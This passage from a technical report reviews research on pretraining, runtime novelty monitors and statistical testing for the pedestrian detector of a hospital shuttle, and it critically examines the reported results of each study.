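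The models failed almost completely on quick, crude doodles. One model named 50.7 percent of doodles correctly when it had trained on doodles of the same objects, but only 1.7 percent when it had trained on doodles of other objects. Its internal processing of doodles overlapped less with its processing of other styles, which may be why what it had learned about the objects from photographs did not carry over to doodles.

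The shuttle's detector could learn a similar shortcut, although none of these studies tested pedestrian detection. If every night recording shows walking adults, the detector may learn that a person in the dark is always a walking adult. This is another reason for the crew to stage several kinds of pedestrian at night, even if they cannot stage all of them.

### Hazards that are rare on the web too

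The three studies are compatible. The 2023 deletion left millions of drawings, so the model could still learn the style from drawings of some objects and apply it to others. Kempf and colleagues propose this as the likely reason accuracy remained high, though they acknowledge that other factors may have contributed. The 2024 experiment removed the style as well. A broad dataset seems to help with new combinations of familiar elements, but to help much less when one of the elements is missing from the data.

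A hazard can be rare on the web even when its parts are common. Few people have published a picture of a wheelchair user half hidden by a parked van on an unlit path, but wheelchairs, parked vans and dark paths are all common subjects. A network with broad pretraining therefore has a reasonable chance of handling the combination, though the sketch results suggest it will probably do less well than one trained on real examples.

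Reflective strips may be a harder case. In the shuttle's headlights, a person wearing them could appear as a few bright bars on a black background. If almost nobody has published pictures like that, the network may lack the features to recognise them, and another billion ordinary photographs would do little to help. In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP correctly named 69 percent of test sketches that had near-duplicates in LAION, but only 35 percent of those least like anything in it. Some of the unusual sketches may just have been harder to recognise, but accuracy also fell faster when the researchers deleted the training images most similar to the test set than when they deleted the same number at random.

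If engineers search a web collection for the full hazard and find nothing, they should search for its elements separately. If each element is common, pretraining on the collection may help with the hazard. If an element is missing, they will have to record it themselves.

### Changing driving conditions one at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested networks that drive a simulated car from camera images. The simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. The tests varied five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the car encountered other cars or animals. Each test drive lasted up to 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and the network succeeded if it reached the end without an error such as leaving the road.

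Most of the networks trained on 14 recorded drives on rural roads on dry summer days, with other cars about. Changing one factor lowered success by these average amounts:

| Change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |

The effect of combined changes was not the sum of their separate effects. Moving to the city at night reduced performance by 29 percent, slightly less than either change did alone. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81 percent, and adding animals raised the loss to 83 percent. Urban surroundings, rain and animals together reduced it by only 22 percent.

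Mallak and Maalouf conclude that a change of season combined with a change from day to night is especially harmful. But a drop from spring to summer can only come from a network trained in spring, and the one they describe was trained on just five drives. The 31 percent figure for night alone comes largely from other networks, some of them much stronger. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the training data rather than the combination of conditions.

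They then tested features from three foundation models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which learn from images and text, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. They kept each foundation model unchanged and trained only a small driving network on its features. The average success rate in unfamiliar conditions rose from 57.2 percent without pretraining to 84.0 percent with DINO, 86.4 percent with CLIP and 88.5 percent with BLIP-2. The driving data contained no cities or night scenes, but the foundation models' training data probably included plenty of both. The gain is therefore good evidence that broad pretraining helps in conditions the engineers did not record, but not that it helps in conditions also missing from the web.

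| Factors changed | No pretraining | DINO | CLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63.3% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Two | 56.3% | 81.9% | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| Three | 49.4% | 85.3% | 89.2% | 89.8% |

The pretrained networks did better with three changes than with two, which seems strange. The detailed results for BLIP-2 suggest this is because its three-change average covers only three environments, including a snowy rural winter with animals, where it succeeded 98.7 percent of the time. Its worst result came after a single change, from the countryside to the city by day, where it succeeded 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent in the city at night. The daytime city recordings may contain harder roads. An average above 85 percent included an environment in which the car failed in about two drives out of five.

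The better features also take longer to compute. The network without pretraining needed about 17 milliseconds per image, compared with about 40 for DINO, 67 for CLIP and 2,355 for BLIP-2. At 15 km/h, the shuttle would travel 17 centimetres while the DINO version processed an image and 9.8 metres while the BLIP-2 version did. The shuttle needs 12.9 metres to react and stop, so BLIP-2 is too slow to use at this speed. Giving the driving network 16 frames instead of one did not help. Without pretraining, its average success fell from 57.2 to 49.2 percent.

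### More drives or more varied drives?

Mallak and Maalouf also asked whether more training data could make up for a lack of variety. They report that going from five recorded drives to 14 raised average success by 11.8 points, but the five drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. A network trained on five summer drives scored 52.4 percent, so the gain within the same season was only 4.8 points. Training on a single autumn drive gave 51.5 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for five spring drives. The choice of drives mattered, although these results can't show exactly why the autumn drive was so useful.

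They also recommend winter training for deployments that expect one change at a time, because a network trained on snowy winter drives succeeded 98 percent of the time after one change. This advice seems doubtful because only one of the environments with listed results differs from the winter training environment by a single factor, and that difference, animals instead of cars, is one of the mildest in the study. Across all unfamiliar environments, the winter network averaged 50.9 percent, slightly below the summer network.

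To test the effect of variety, the BLIP-2 version was trained on one, two or three environments: first the rural summer day, then rural nights as well, then also the city by day. Success in the original environment fell only slightly, from 100 percent with one environment to 98.3 with two and 98.9 with three. Success in the city by day rose from 60.6 to 70.1 percent when rural nights were added, before the network had trained on any city. In the city in rain, success was 80.7 percent with one environment, 78.7 with two and 93.1 with three. But in the snowy winter it fell from 99.1 percent with one environment to 94.1 with three.

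A specialist network kept a small advantage in the environment it was trained for, while a network trained on more varied data did better in some environments where the specialist was weak. Mallak and Maalouf recommend specialising when deployment stays close to one environment. The protocol specifies 100 test drives per environment, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge that the results come from a simulator and that the factors are coarse. The study gives the shuttle's engineers a way of testing and a reason to use pretrained features, but it gives no miss rates for pedestrians because none of the factors involves them.

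Varied training data matters more to the hospital than the advice to specialise might suggest, because even a fixed route includes day and night, several kinds of weather and many kinds of pedestrian.

### How a network can overlook novelty

No dataset will cover everything, so the shuttle also needs its runtime monitor. Novelty detectors, the kind of monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs, commonly use one of two methods. A distance-based detector compares a new image q with the stored training images and finds the distance to the nearest one,

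min d(q, x) over all training images x.

A density-based detector estimates a probability density P(q), which measures how common images like q are in the training data, and uses −log P(q) as its novelty score. In both cases, the shuttle slows or stops if the score exceeds a threshold.

Distances between raw pixels are of little use, so modern detectors compare the features that a neural network computes from the images. Dietterich points out that training teaches a network only the features it needs for its task, and those may not distinguish a new object from a familiar one.

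A network that only has to tell pedestrians from cars might learn a single feature, the ratio of height to width, which is about 3 for pedestrians and 0.5 for cars. A tall linen trolley crossing the road also has a ratio of 3, so its distance from the nearest pedestrian in feature space is zero and the monitor raises no alarm. If the network had a second feature for metal surfaces, with a value of 0.1 for pedestrians and 0.9 for the trolley, the distance would be 0.8. Lowering the alarm threshold can't fix the single-feature network, because the trolley and the pedestrian have the same feature value.

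Dietterich illustrates the problem with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. He and a colleague trained a network on six of the classes and tested it on the other four. In the network's 384-dimensional feature space, training had moved the known classes away from the centre. Most of the unknown images stayed near the centre, but many fell inside the clusters of known classes, where a distance or density score would rate them as normal.

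His remedy is to learn features from all available data, together with synthetic images and artificial variations such as added rain and snow. Even if a detector had never trained on a Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board, a broadly trained network should have features that represent it and separate it from everything in the detector's training data.

This means web data can be useful even if the unforeseen object doesn't appear in it, as long as the collection contains the elements that make the object look different. But the CLIP studies suggest that broad training may also leave out a feature. Dietterich concedes that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty".

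The monitor also needs the hospital's own recordings. A foundation model may have been trained on images of ambulance crews in reflective clothing even if the shuttle's detector was not. The engineers should therefore compute features with the foundation model but measure distances from the detector's training images.

### Predicting missed people

Novelty and danger are not the same. A bright new flower bed is novel but harmless, while the detector may miss a small figure in the distance on a completely ordinary day. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed anyone in an image. It works in four steps:

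1. The detector, a widely used model called YOLOv8, processes the image, and the monitor takes a copy of its internal features.
2. DINO processes the same image separately.
3. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into lists of 64 numbers.
4. The monitor calculates the cosine similarity of the lists and rejects the image if it is too low.

The training images came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked the people. An image counted as safe if YOLOv8 found everyone in it, and unsafe otherwise. Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to reject 5 percent of the safe images.

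Without the monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people in the test photographs. In the images the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5 percent. The monitor raises the detection rate only by rejecting images, and the vehicle still has to respond safely to each rejection.

Three standard novelty detectors using YOLOv8's features barely helped, reaching 65.1 to 65.5 percent, but they learned only from safe images, while the new monitor also learned from examples of failure. A monitor that used the same failure labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1 percent. Another that used both sets of features but replaced the cosine similarity with an ordinary small network reached 83.7 percent, so the choice of similarity measure contributed little. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report a monitor trained on the failure labels with YOLOv8's features alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the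 gain comes from DINO.

They also tested the monitor on unfamiliar kinds of image without changing its threshold.

| Test images | People found, all images | People found, accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% |

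The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85 percent for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but its results contradict this. In bad weather, the unfamiliar condition most relevant to the shuttle, the monitor reduced the share of missed people by only about a sixth. A simple distance-based detector averaged 32.8 percent on the unfamiliar images, nearly as good as the new monitor.

YOLOv8 missed 88 percent of the people in the tattoo pictures that the monitor accepted, so many images were evidently strange enough to make the detector fail without triggering the monitor. This happened even though, in theory, the monitor should warn by default. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is near zero, and an image that confuses either network should fall below the threshold.

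A false-alarm rate of 5 percent may also be too high for the hospital. A shuttle that checked ten images per second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. The alarms would come in clusters because neighbouring frames are similar, but a shuttle that braked at each one would still be barely usable. It could instead slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarms continued. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that running DINO alongside the detector adds significant delay, and that the monitor could perform worse on images very different from DINO's training data.

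### Setting requirements for a monitor

Some failures happen inside the ODD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish inputs outside the ODD from inputs inside it that the model has not learned to handle. For the shuttle, heavy snow is outside the ODD. A patient with a drip stand is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples, or the model may not have learned from the examples it had. A monitor that only checks the weather against the written ODD would miss both of these training problems.

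Hodge and colleagues report in their survey of detection methods that distance and density methods often scale poorly to large or high-dimensional data and are sensitive to noise and to wrong assumptions about how the data are distributed. Methods that learn from labelled examples tend to perform better, but they need complete and accurate labels. The survey cites a comparison by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues in which labelling errors in the training data clearly reduced the performance of 20 detection methods. Many of these methods could not distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one that the model had misclassified.

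A monitor can be part of the perception model or run as a separate algorithm. A built-in monitor is more efficient, but its performance depends closely on the model it monitors, so it may fail in the same conditions. A separate monitor provides an independent check but requires more computation. Using DINO makes a monitor less dependent on the detector's features, but both networks can still fail in a condition that neither was trained on.

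Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" monitor. The shuttle's engineers could require an alarm in at least 90 percent of encounters where the detector misses someone, and at most one unnecessary stop per day.

To estimate the monitor's detection rate in new conditions, the engineers could copy the CIFAR-10 experiment. They would train both the detector and the monitor without any pictures of drip stands, then count how often the monitor raises an alarm when the detector misses a patient with a drip stand. Repeating this with beds, wheelchairs and reflective clothing would give a range of detection rates. If the monitor catches 95 percent of the misses involving beds but only 40 percent of those involving reflective clothing, the engineers should not assume it will catch 90 percent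 of the misses involving a hazard they haven't thought of.

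## Combining broad pretraining with context-specific training

The usual way to combine the two kinds of data is to train on one and then the other. The shuttle's engineers would download a network pretrained on web images, then train it further on the hospital's labelled recordings. The main danger is that the further training damages what the network learned from the web images.

### Freezing the backbone or fine-tuning it

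The procedure has three steps:

1. The engineers take the pretrained backbone, the large part of the network that turns an image into features. Many current backbones cut the image into small square patches and produce a list of numbers for each patch.
2. They attach a head, a much smaller network that turns these features into boxes. Its parameters start at random values.
3. They train on the hospital's images. If they freeze the backbone, the training algorithm adjusts only the head. If they fine-tune the whole network, it adjusts the backbone as well.

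Freezing the backbone leaves far fewer parameters to adjust, so the model is less able to memorise a small dataset. But the head can only use the backbone's features, so it can't separate two objects whose features are the same.

Fine-tuning the whole network can fix this, but it can also erase robustness, because the loss depends only on the hospital's images. Suppose the backbone has one feature for the outline of a body and another for the contrast between clothes and tarmac. In daytime recordings both indicate a pedestrian, so the network can lower its loss by relying on whichever is easier. If that is contrast, the parameters behind the outline feature may drift without raising the loss, because the network can detect the pedestrians in the training images without it. The detector then fails at night, when contrast disappears.

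The randomly initialized head adds to the problem because its first errors are large and arbitrary, and they change the backbone's parameters before the head has learned anything. A common precaution is to train the head alone first, then unfreeze the backbone and continue training in much smaller steps.

### Averaging the weights

Weight interpolation is a way to recover some of the lost robustness after fine-tuning. The engineers keep a copy of the network from before fine-tuning and average the two sets of parameters, also called weights:

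new weights = (1 − a) × pretrained weights + a × fine-tuned weights,

where a is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the same size, so it runs no more slowly.

If fine-tuning has moved the weights only a little, the network's output changes roughly in proportion to a. The averaged network's score for an image is then close to the average of the two original scores. In this invented example, the detector reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5:

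| Image | Pretrained (a = 0) | Averaged (a = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on the unlit path | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Patient in a bed, by day | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Each original network misses one of the two people, and the averaged network finds both. Averaging works because the networks make different mistakes and each is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

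Wortsman and colleagues tested the method on CLIP in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022). On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the method improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. The tests involved naming the object in a picture, so the gain for a pedestrian detector could be quite different.

CLIP can also name objects before any fine-tuning, but a backbone without a detection head can't predict bounding boxes. The shuttle's engineers would therefore have to train a head on the frozen backbone, save that network, fine-tune all its weights, and average the saved and fine-tuned versions. They can't average networks trained from different random starting points, because different weights may encode the same feature in each. They also need images from conditions they left out of training, such as a few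 winter evenings, to choose an averaging weight, a, that preserves robustness.

### How DINOv3 selects its images

DINOv3 is a family of backbones from Meta that learn from images without labels or captions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts that had passed the platform's content moderation. They built the training data from three parts:

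- **Clustering.** An earlier model, DINOv2, computed features for the images, and an algorithm sorted them into 200 million small clusters. It merged these step by step into 25,000 large ones. Siméoni and colleagues then sampled evenly across the clusters, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones, and kept 1.689 billion images.
- **Retrieval.** They searched the pool for images similar to those in selected smaller datasets.
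- **Existing datasets.** They added public research collections, including ImageNet and a set of street-level photographs.

To check whether the selection mattered, they trained models on different versions of the data for a fifth of the usual number of steps. The scores below are percentages.

| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | Plant and animal species | Paris landmarks |
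|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Combination | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selection made a big difference for species and landmarks and a small one for everyday objects. The combination did best on every test, although its lead on ImageNet may be partly due to the ImageNet pictures in its training data.

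Siméoni and colleagues overstate the case when they write that clustering guarantees balanced coverage of all visual concepts on the web. The pool contains only what people post publicly on Instagram, and the clusters separate only what DINOv2 could distinguish. If DINOv2 put pictures of drip stands and coat stands in the same cluster, sampling evenly across clusters would not make drip stands less rare.

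### What the frozen features achieve

A detector has to locate objects as well as recognise them, and long training turned out to harm this ability. After about 200,000 steps, the models still got better at naming pictures but got worse at outlining the objects in them, because the features of unrelated patches had become too similar. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with an extra term in the loss,

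‖X Xᵀ − X₀ X₀ᵀ‖².

Each row of X contains the current network's features for one patch, scaled to length 1. X₀ contains the features from an earlier, less damaged version of the network. X Xᵀ therefore lists the similarity of every pair of patches. The extra term penalises changes in these similarities but lets the features themselves change. Within about 10,000 further steps, the network regained its accuracy at outlining objects.

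This matters for the shuttle because pedestrians appear small in its images. DINOv3's patches are 16 pixels wide, so a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, 85 pixels tall and about 25 wide, covers roughly five patches vertically and one and a half horizontally.

Siméoni and colleagues froze the largest DINOv3 backbone, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and trained a detection head with 100 million. They tested the detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and on COCO-O, which contains the same kinds of object in six styles and conditions that differ from COCO's. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes.

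| Detector | Parameters trained for detection | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, fine-tuned | 300 million | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| PEspatial, fine-tuned | 2 billion | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 100 million | 65.6 | 66.4 |

The frozen DINOv3 detector was barely ahead on ordinary photographs but led by more than two points on the shifted ones. Freezing the backbone may not explain this lead, because the three backbones also differ in size and pretraining data. The head also needed many labelled images. It trained on Objects365, a large public detection dataset, and then on COCO's 118,000 images.

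The shuttle would probably need one of the smaller versions that Meta trained to imitate the largest model. Siméoni and colleagues report that one of these performs nearly as well as the largest model on many tasks, but the detection scores above are only for the largest model. Those scores are also averages over many kinds of object, so they don't measure how many people the detector misses on a dark path.

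### Frozen backbones in driving

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of freezing more cleanly. They used an image generator to redraw each of 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, snow, dusk, dust and motion blur, while keeping the road and other vehicles in place. A change in a planner's score should therefore come from the change in appearance. The score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar criteria.

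They tested three planners in three versions: with its original backbone, with the same backbone trained on five of the styles as well, and with a frozen DINOv3 backbone that had not trained on any of them. All the tests used the other five styles. The planners' scores fell by these amounts:

| Planner | Original backbone | Original backbone, five extra styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
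| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

These comparisons change the backbone as well as the training, but Wang and colleagues also trained the LTF planner twice with the same small DINOv3 backbone, once frozen and once fully fine-tuned. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images, but on the restyled images the frozen version scored 84.5 and the fine-tuned one 79.9. The fine-tuned version lost 7.5 percent of its score, not much less than the 10.1 percent LTF lost with its original backbone. Full fine-tuning removed much of the benefit of broad pretraining, but this showed up only on the restyled images.

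The head needs enough capacity to make use of frozen features. On the standard test, a head with two simple layers scored 81.4, one with four layers scored 84.4, and one with four layers plus a part that combines neighbouring patches scored 86.6. Poor results with a very small head therefore don't mean that a team has to unfreeze the backbone.

None of the ten styles is night, the condition the hospital worries about most. The redrawn scenes are also meant to keep all their contents, whereas real darkness can hide a person completely. The benchmark therefore tests whether a planner can handle a change in appearance when no information is lost, which is easier than handling missing information.

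The evidence from parking is less clear. In *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car on 800 expert parking manoeuvres in sunny conditions around noon, then tested it in other weather. They compared a network trained end to end, from camera images to controls, with two versions that used DINOv2 as the backbone. The table shows how often the car parked in the right space.

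| Backbone | Training weather | Mild change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, trained end to end | 86% | 39% | 32% |
| DINOv2, unfrozen | 78% | 51% | 89% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 84% | 86% | 78% |

On average, the frozen version did best, with 83 percent against 73 for the unfrozen version and 52 for EfficientNet. But the unfrozen version beat the frozen one under the largest change, to low sun and rain, where it also did better than in the weather it was trained on. There is no obvious reason why those conditions would make parking easier. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 13 to 31 points for the unfrozen version. The study is good evidence for using a broadly pretrained backbone, but only weak evidence about whether to freeze it.

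It also shows that stable features don't guarantee stable outputs. Wu and colleagues measured how much the car's distance estimates changed with the weather. The estimates changed only 6 percent less with frozen DINOv2 features than with EfficientNet, because the layers that turn features into distances were trained only on sunny scenes. Even with a frozen backbone, the shuttle's engineers should check both the detector's distance estimates and its bounding boxes in bad weather.

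In their own design, Wu and colleagues kept the backbone frozen, trained perception separately from planning and replaced the planner. The system parked correctly at least 91 percent of the time in each of the three kinds of weather. In a digital reconstruction of a real car park, it sometimes succeeded but often failed.

### Does closer pretraining data help?

The hospital could also look for a backbone pretrained on images closer to its task than Instagram photos. Krones (2026) tested this idea directly in *From pre-training to downstream performance*. He took a small transformer with ImageNet weights, pretrained it further on 100,000 medical images, and then fine-tuned it to recognise diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The scores are AUC values, for which guessing gives 0.5.

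| Pretraining | NIH | Hanoi | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.625 |
| ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.725 |
| ImageNet, then chest X-rays | 0.804 | 0.914 | 0.749 |
| ImageNet, then retina scans | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| ImageNet, then chest CT | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.719 |

Pretraining on chest X-rays from another hospital helped, most of all on the images from Hanoi. Chest CT shows the same organs, but pretraining on it gave worse results than using ImageNet alone. The drop in performance was clear on the NIH images and small or uncertain elsewhere.

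Krones suggests that the network may forget what it learned from ImageNet, and the other results support this. A network pretrained on CT from random weights scored 0.757 at the NIH, almost the same as the 0.761 scored by the network that started from ImageNet. The long CT training had apparently erased nearly all of the benefit of starting from ImageNet. The CT images may also have been less varied than one would expect from their number, because Krones counted every slice of a scan as a separate image, and neighbouring slices look alike.

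The choice of network also mattered. ResNet50, an older network, scored 0.803 on the NIH images with ImageNet weights alone, matching the transformer with X-ray pretraining. It fell behind on the images from Hanoi (0.852) and Stanford (0.712). If Krones had tested only on the NIH images, the extra pretraining would have appeared to offer no advantage over using a ResNet50.

Indoor photographs of hospital wards might be similarly misleading as training data for the shuttle. They show patients, beds and drip stands, but the light, viewpoint and background are wrong.

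Narrow pretraining can also hurt models for satellite imagery. In *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2025) pretrained two models on sets of images from different places. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' features with 100 labelled examples per continent, repeating each test 50 times. One model was tested on identifying a location's ecological zone. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with misses and false alarms, was 0.68 in Asia after pretraining on images from random places around the world, 0.57 with images from around large cities, and 0.42 with images of intact forest, compared with 0.47 without any pretraining.

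The choice of pretraining images mattered much less for the other model, which distinguished cropland from other land. City images worked as well as global ones, and the scores on any continent differed by no more than 0.05. But on both tasks, pretraining only on forest was worse in four of the six continents than not pretraining at all. The exceptions were South America and Oceania, much of which Purohit and colleagues describe as covered by such forest.

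The ecological model receives only a latitude and longitude when in use, so it is unusually sensitive to where its pretraining images came from. A camera-based detector would probably be affected less. The differences also shrank once there were thousands of labelled examples. For the hospital, this suggests the choice of pretraining data matters most in conditions with few labelled encounters, such as wheelchair users on the unlit path.

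### Pretraining on driving data

Driving datasets seem a closer match, but combining them is not straightforward. In *Self-Supervised Pre-training with Combined Datasets for 3D Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) pretrained a camera and lidar network on unlabelled frames from three driving datasets, nuScenes, Lyft and ONCE. The network learned by filling in hidden parts of images and by matching camera and lidar data from the same spot. They then fine-tuned it on a fifth of nuScenes.

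The detector had a mean average precision of 53.3 when pretrained on nuScenes alone and 52.4 when pretrained on a simple mixture of all three datasets. The datasets' cameras point in different directions and their lidars have 32, 64 and 40 beams, and these differences seem to have cancelled out the benefit of the extra data. Giving each dataset its own small set of parameters to handle these differences raised the score to 53.6.

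With this method, increasing the data from 40,000 to 250,000 frames raised the detection score only from 53.6 to 54.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The score for labelling road areas on a map rose more, from 38.9 to 42.3. Pretraining on nuScenes alone gave a detection score of 55.5 in a separate experiment, apparently with different training settings. The settings therefore seem to have mattered more for detection than the additional frames.

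YouTube offers far more driving footage, but without labels or calibration. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Strong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used existing models to estimate from whole clips the shape of the scene, the camera's movement, the type of each object and which objects were moving. A new network was then trained to predict all of this from only the first few frames, using about 2 million samples from the YouTube driving collection OpenDV.

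Strong and colleagues then froze the network's encoder and trained a planner on labelled driving data. The table shows planning scores out of 100 for different shares of the labelled data. π³ is the model the new network started from.

| Frozen encoder | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.0 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| π³ | 56.2 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| With YouTube video | 66.3 | 81.4 | 85.2 |
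| With twice as much video | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |

Training on video added 10 points to π³'s score when labels were very scarce and 2.4 when they were plentiful. The new encoder with a tenth of the labels matched DINOv3 with all of them. Doubling the amount of video helped a great deal with 1 percent of the labels but not at all with 100 percent. The satellite study showed the same pattern, which makes web video most attractive to a team with few recordings of its own.

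The encoder started from DINOv2 weights, so the video added to image pretraining rather than replacing it. The method also needs labels indirectly, because one of the helper models was trained on labelled street scenes. Strong and colleagues did the work at Applied Intuition, which develops driving software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

As with the NVIDIA driving data, better scores may not mean better driving. In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) pretrained models to predict the next frames of OpenDV videos and then taught them to drive. Larger models and more data brought the planned paths closer to those of human drivers. But when the models steered in simulation, neither model size nor more data consistently improved the safety measures.

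### Using the hospital's images to search the web

Retrieval, which supplied part of DINOv3's training data, is a compromise between using a web collection as it is and recording all the training images on site. It works like the embedding search of LAION's images, but the queries are the hospital's own images, called seeds, instead of words. For each seed, the search might return the 100 most similar web images. The engineers then remove duplicates and pretrain the backbone further on the remaining images.

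With 1,000 seeds, this gives up to 100,000 images that resemble the site. Five seeds showing wheelchair users at night could add as many as 500 images of such scenes, far more than the crew could stage in an evening.

However, the selected images will have the same gaps as the seeds. If 950 of the 1,000 seeds show adults walking in daylight, about 95 percent of the retrieved images probably will too. If no seed shows reflective clothing, the program never searches for it, even if the web collection has thousands of examples. The engineers may trust the dataset more because it is a hundred times larger, but it still lacks the conditions missing from the seeds.

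Siméoni and colleagues did not test for this effect, but their comparison of selection methods may hint at it. Retrieval alone did very well on ImageNet and on species recognition. On ObjectNet, which has unusual angles and backgrounds, it scored only 0.4 points higher than unselected images, compared with 2 points higher for clustering. This may be because retrieval favours images that resemble the seeds, while clustering also keeps images that don't.

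The engineers can reduce the risk by retrieving the same number of images for each condition in the ODD, regardless of how many seeds it has. For conditions without seeds, they can search with a text description. They should also mix in a broad, evenly sampled set of web images, as Siméoni and colleagues did. Cropping the seeds to the pedestrian would help too, because a search using an image of a distant porter in a dark car park may otherwise return images of empty car parks. The test recordings must stay out of the seed set, or the engineers will be selecting training images that resemble the test.

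## Testing the trained model in its operating context

The shuttle's engineers have to measure how often the finished detector will miss people at the hospital, using recordings that represent the hospital and that nobody used to build the detector. The results so far come from sketches, simulated drives, chest X-rays and everyday photographs. They can help the engineers decide how to train the detector, but the engineers can't infer its miss rate at the hospital from these results, the size of the pretraining collection, or the care that went into the site recordings.

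### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose the engineers want to claim that the detector fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. An encounter is one person coming near the shuttle's path, and the detector fails if it misses that person in more than one frame in five within 15 metres. If the true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want this chance to be at most d, so that a detector at or above the limit would rarely pass. Taking logarithms gives

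n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − p),

which for small p is very close to ln(1/d) / p. At 95 percent confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so the engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. This is the 3/n rule from the audit of web images, solved for n.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) gives the same bound for lidar object detection and points out that it is a minimum. This minimum applies separately to every condition and assumes no failures. With one failure, the engineers would need about 47,000 encounters in total, and with two, about 63,000. They also have to fix the number of encounters in advance. If they plan 30,000 and add 17,000 more when exactly one failure occurs, a detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes 7.7 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

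A detector can pass the test reliably only if its failure rate is well below the limit. One that fails once in 30,000 encounters, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it must fail no more than once in about 284,000 encounters.

A target of one failure in 10,000 encounters is not strict, since a shuttle with 200 encounters a day could still have a detector failure every 50 days on average. Showing a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ would take roughly three billion failure-free runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which is about software in general.

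Showing that a detector is bad takes far less data than showing that it is good. If the detector's failure rate were at the limit, the probability of three or more failures in the first 1,000 encounters would be about 1 in 6,500. The engineers should therefore start with the conditions they trust least, because a poor detector may fail there on the first evening of testing.

At 200 pedestrian encounters a day, reaching 30,000 takes 150 days. But if one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, reaching 30,000 encounters with wheelchair users would take 82 years. Staging 30,000 encounters at three minutes each takes 1,500 hours for one condition. Staging them for all 30 combinations of light and posture in the coverage count takes 45,000 hours, or about 25 years for one crew.

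The engineers will therefore have to make a weaker claim for most conditions. A test of 300 encounters without a failure supports a limit of one failure in 100 and takes 15 hours to stage, so the crew could test all 30 combinations in 450 hours. However, each of the 30 tests could pass wrongly. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 100 in every combination, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 80 percent. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the engineers can divide d by 30, which raises the number of encounters per combination to about 640.

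### Why similar frames count for less

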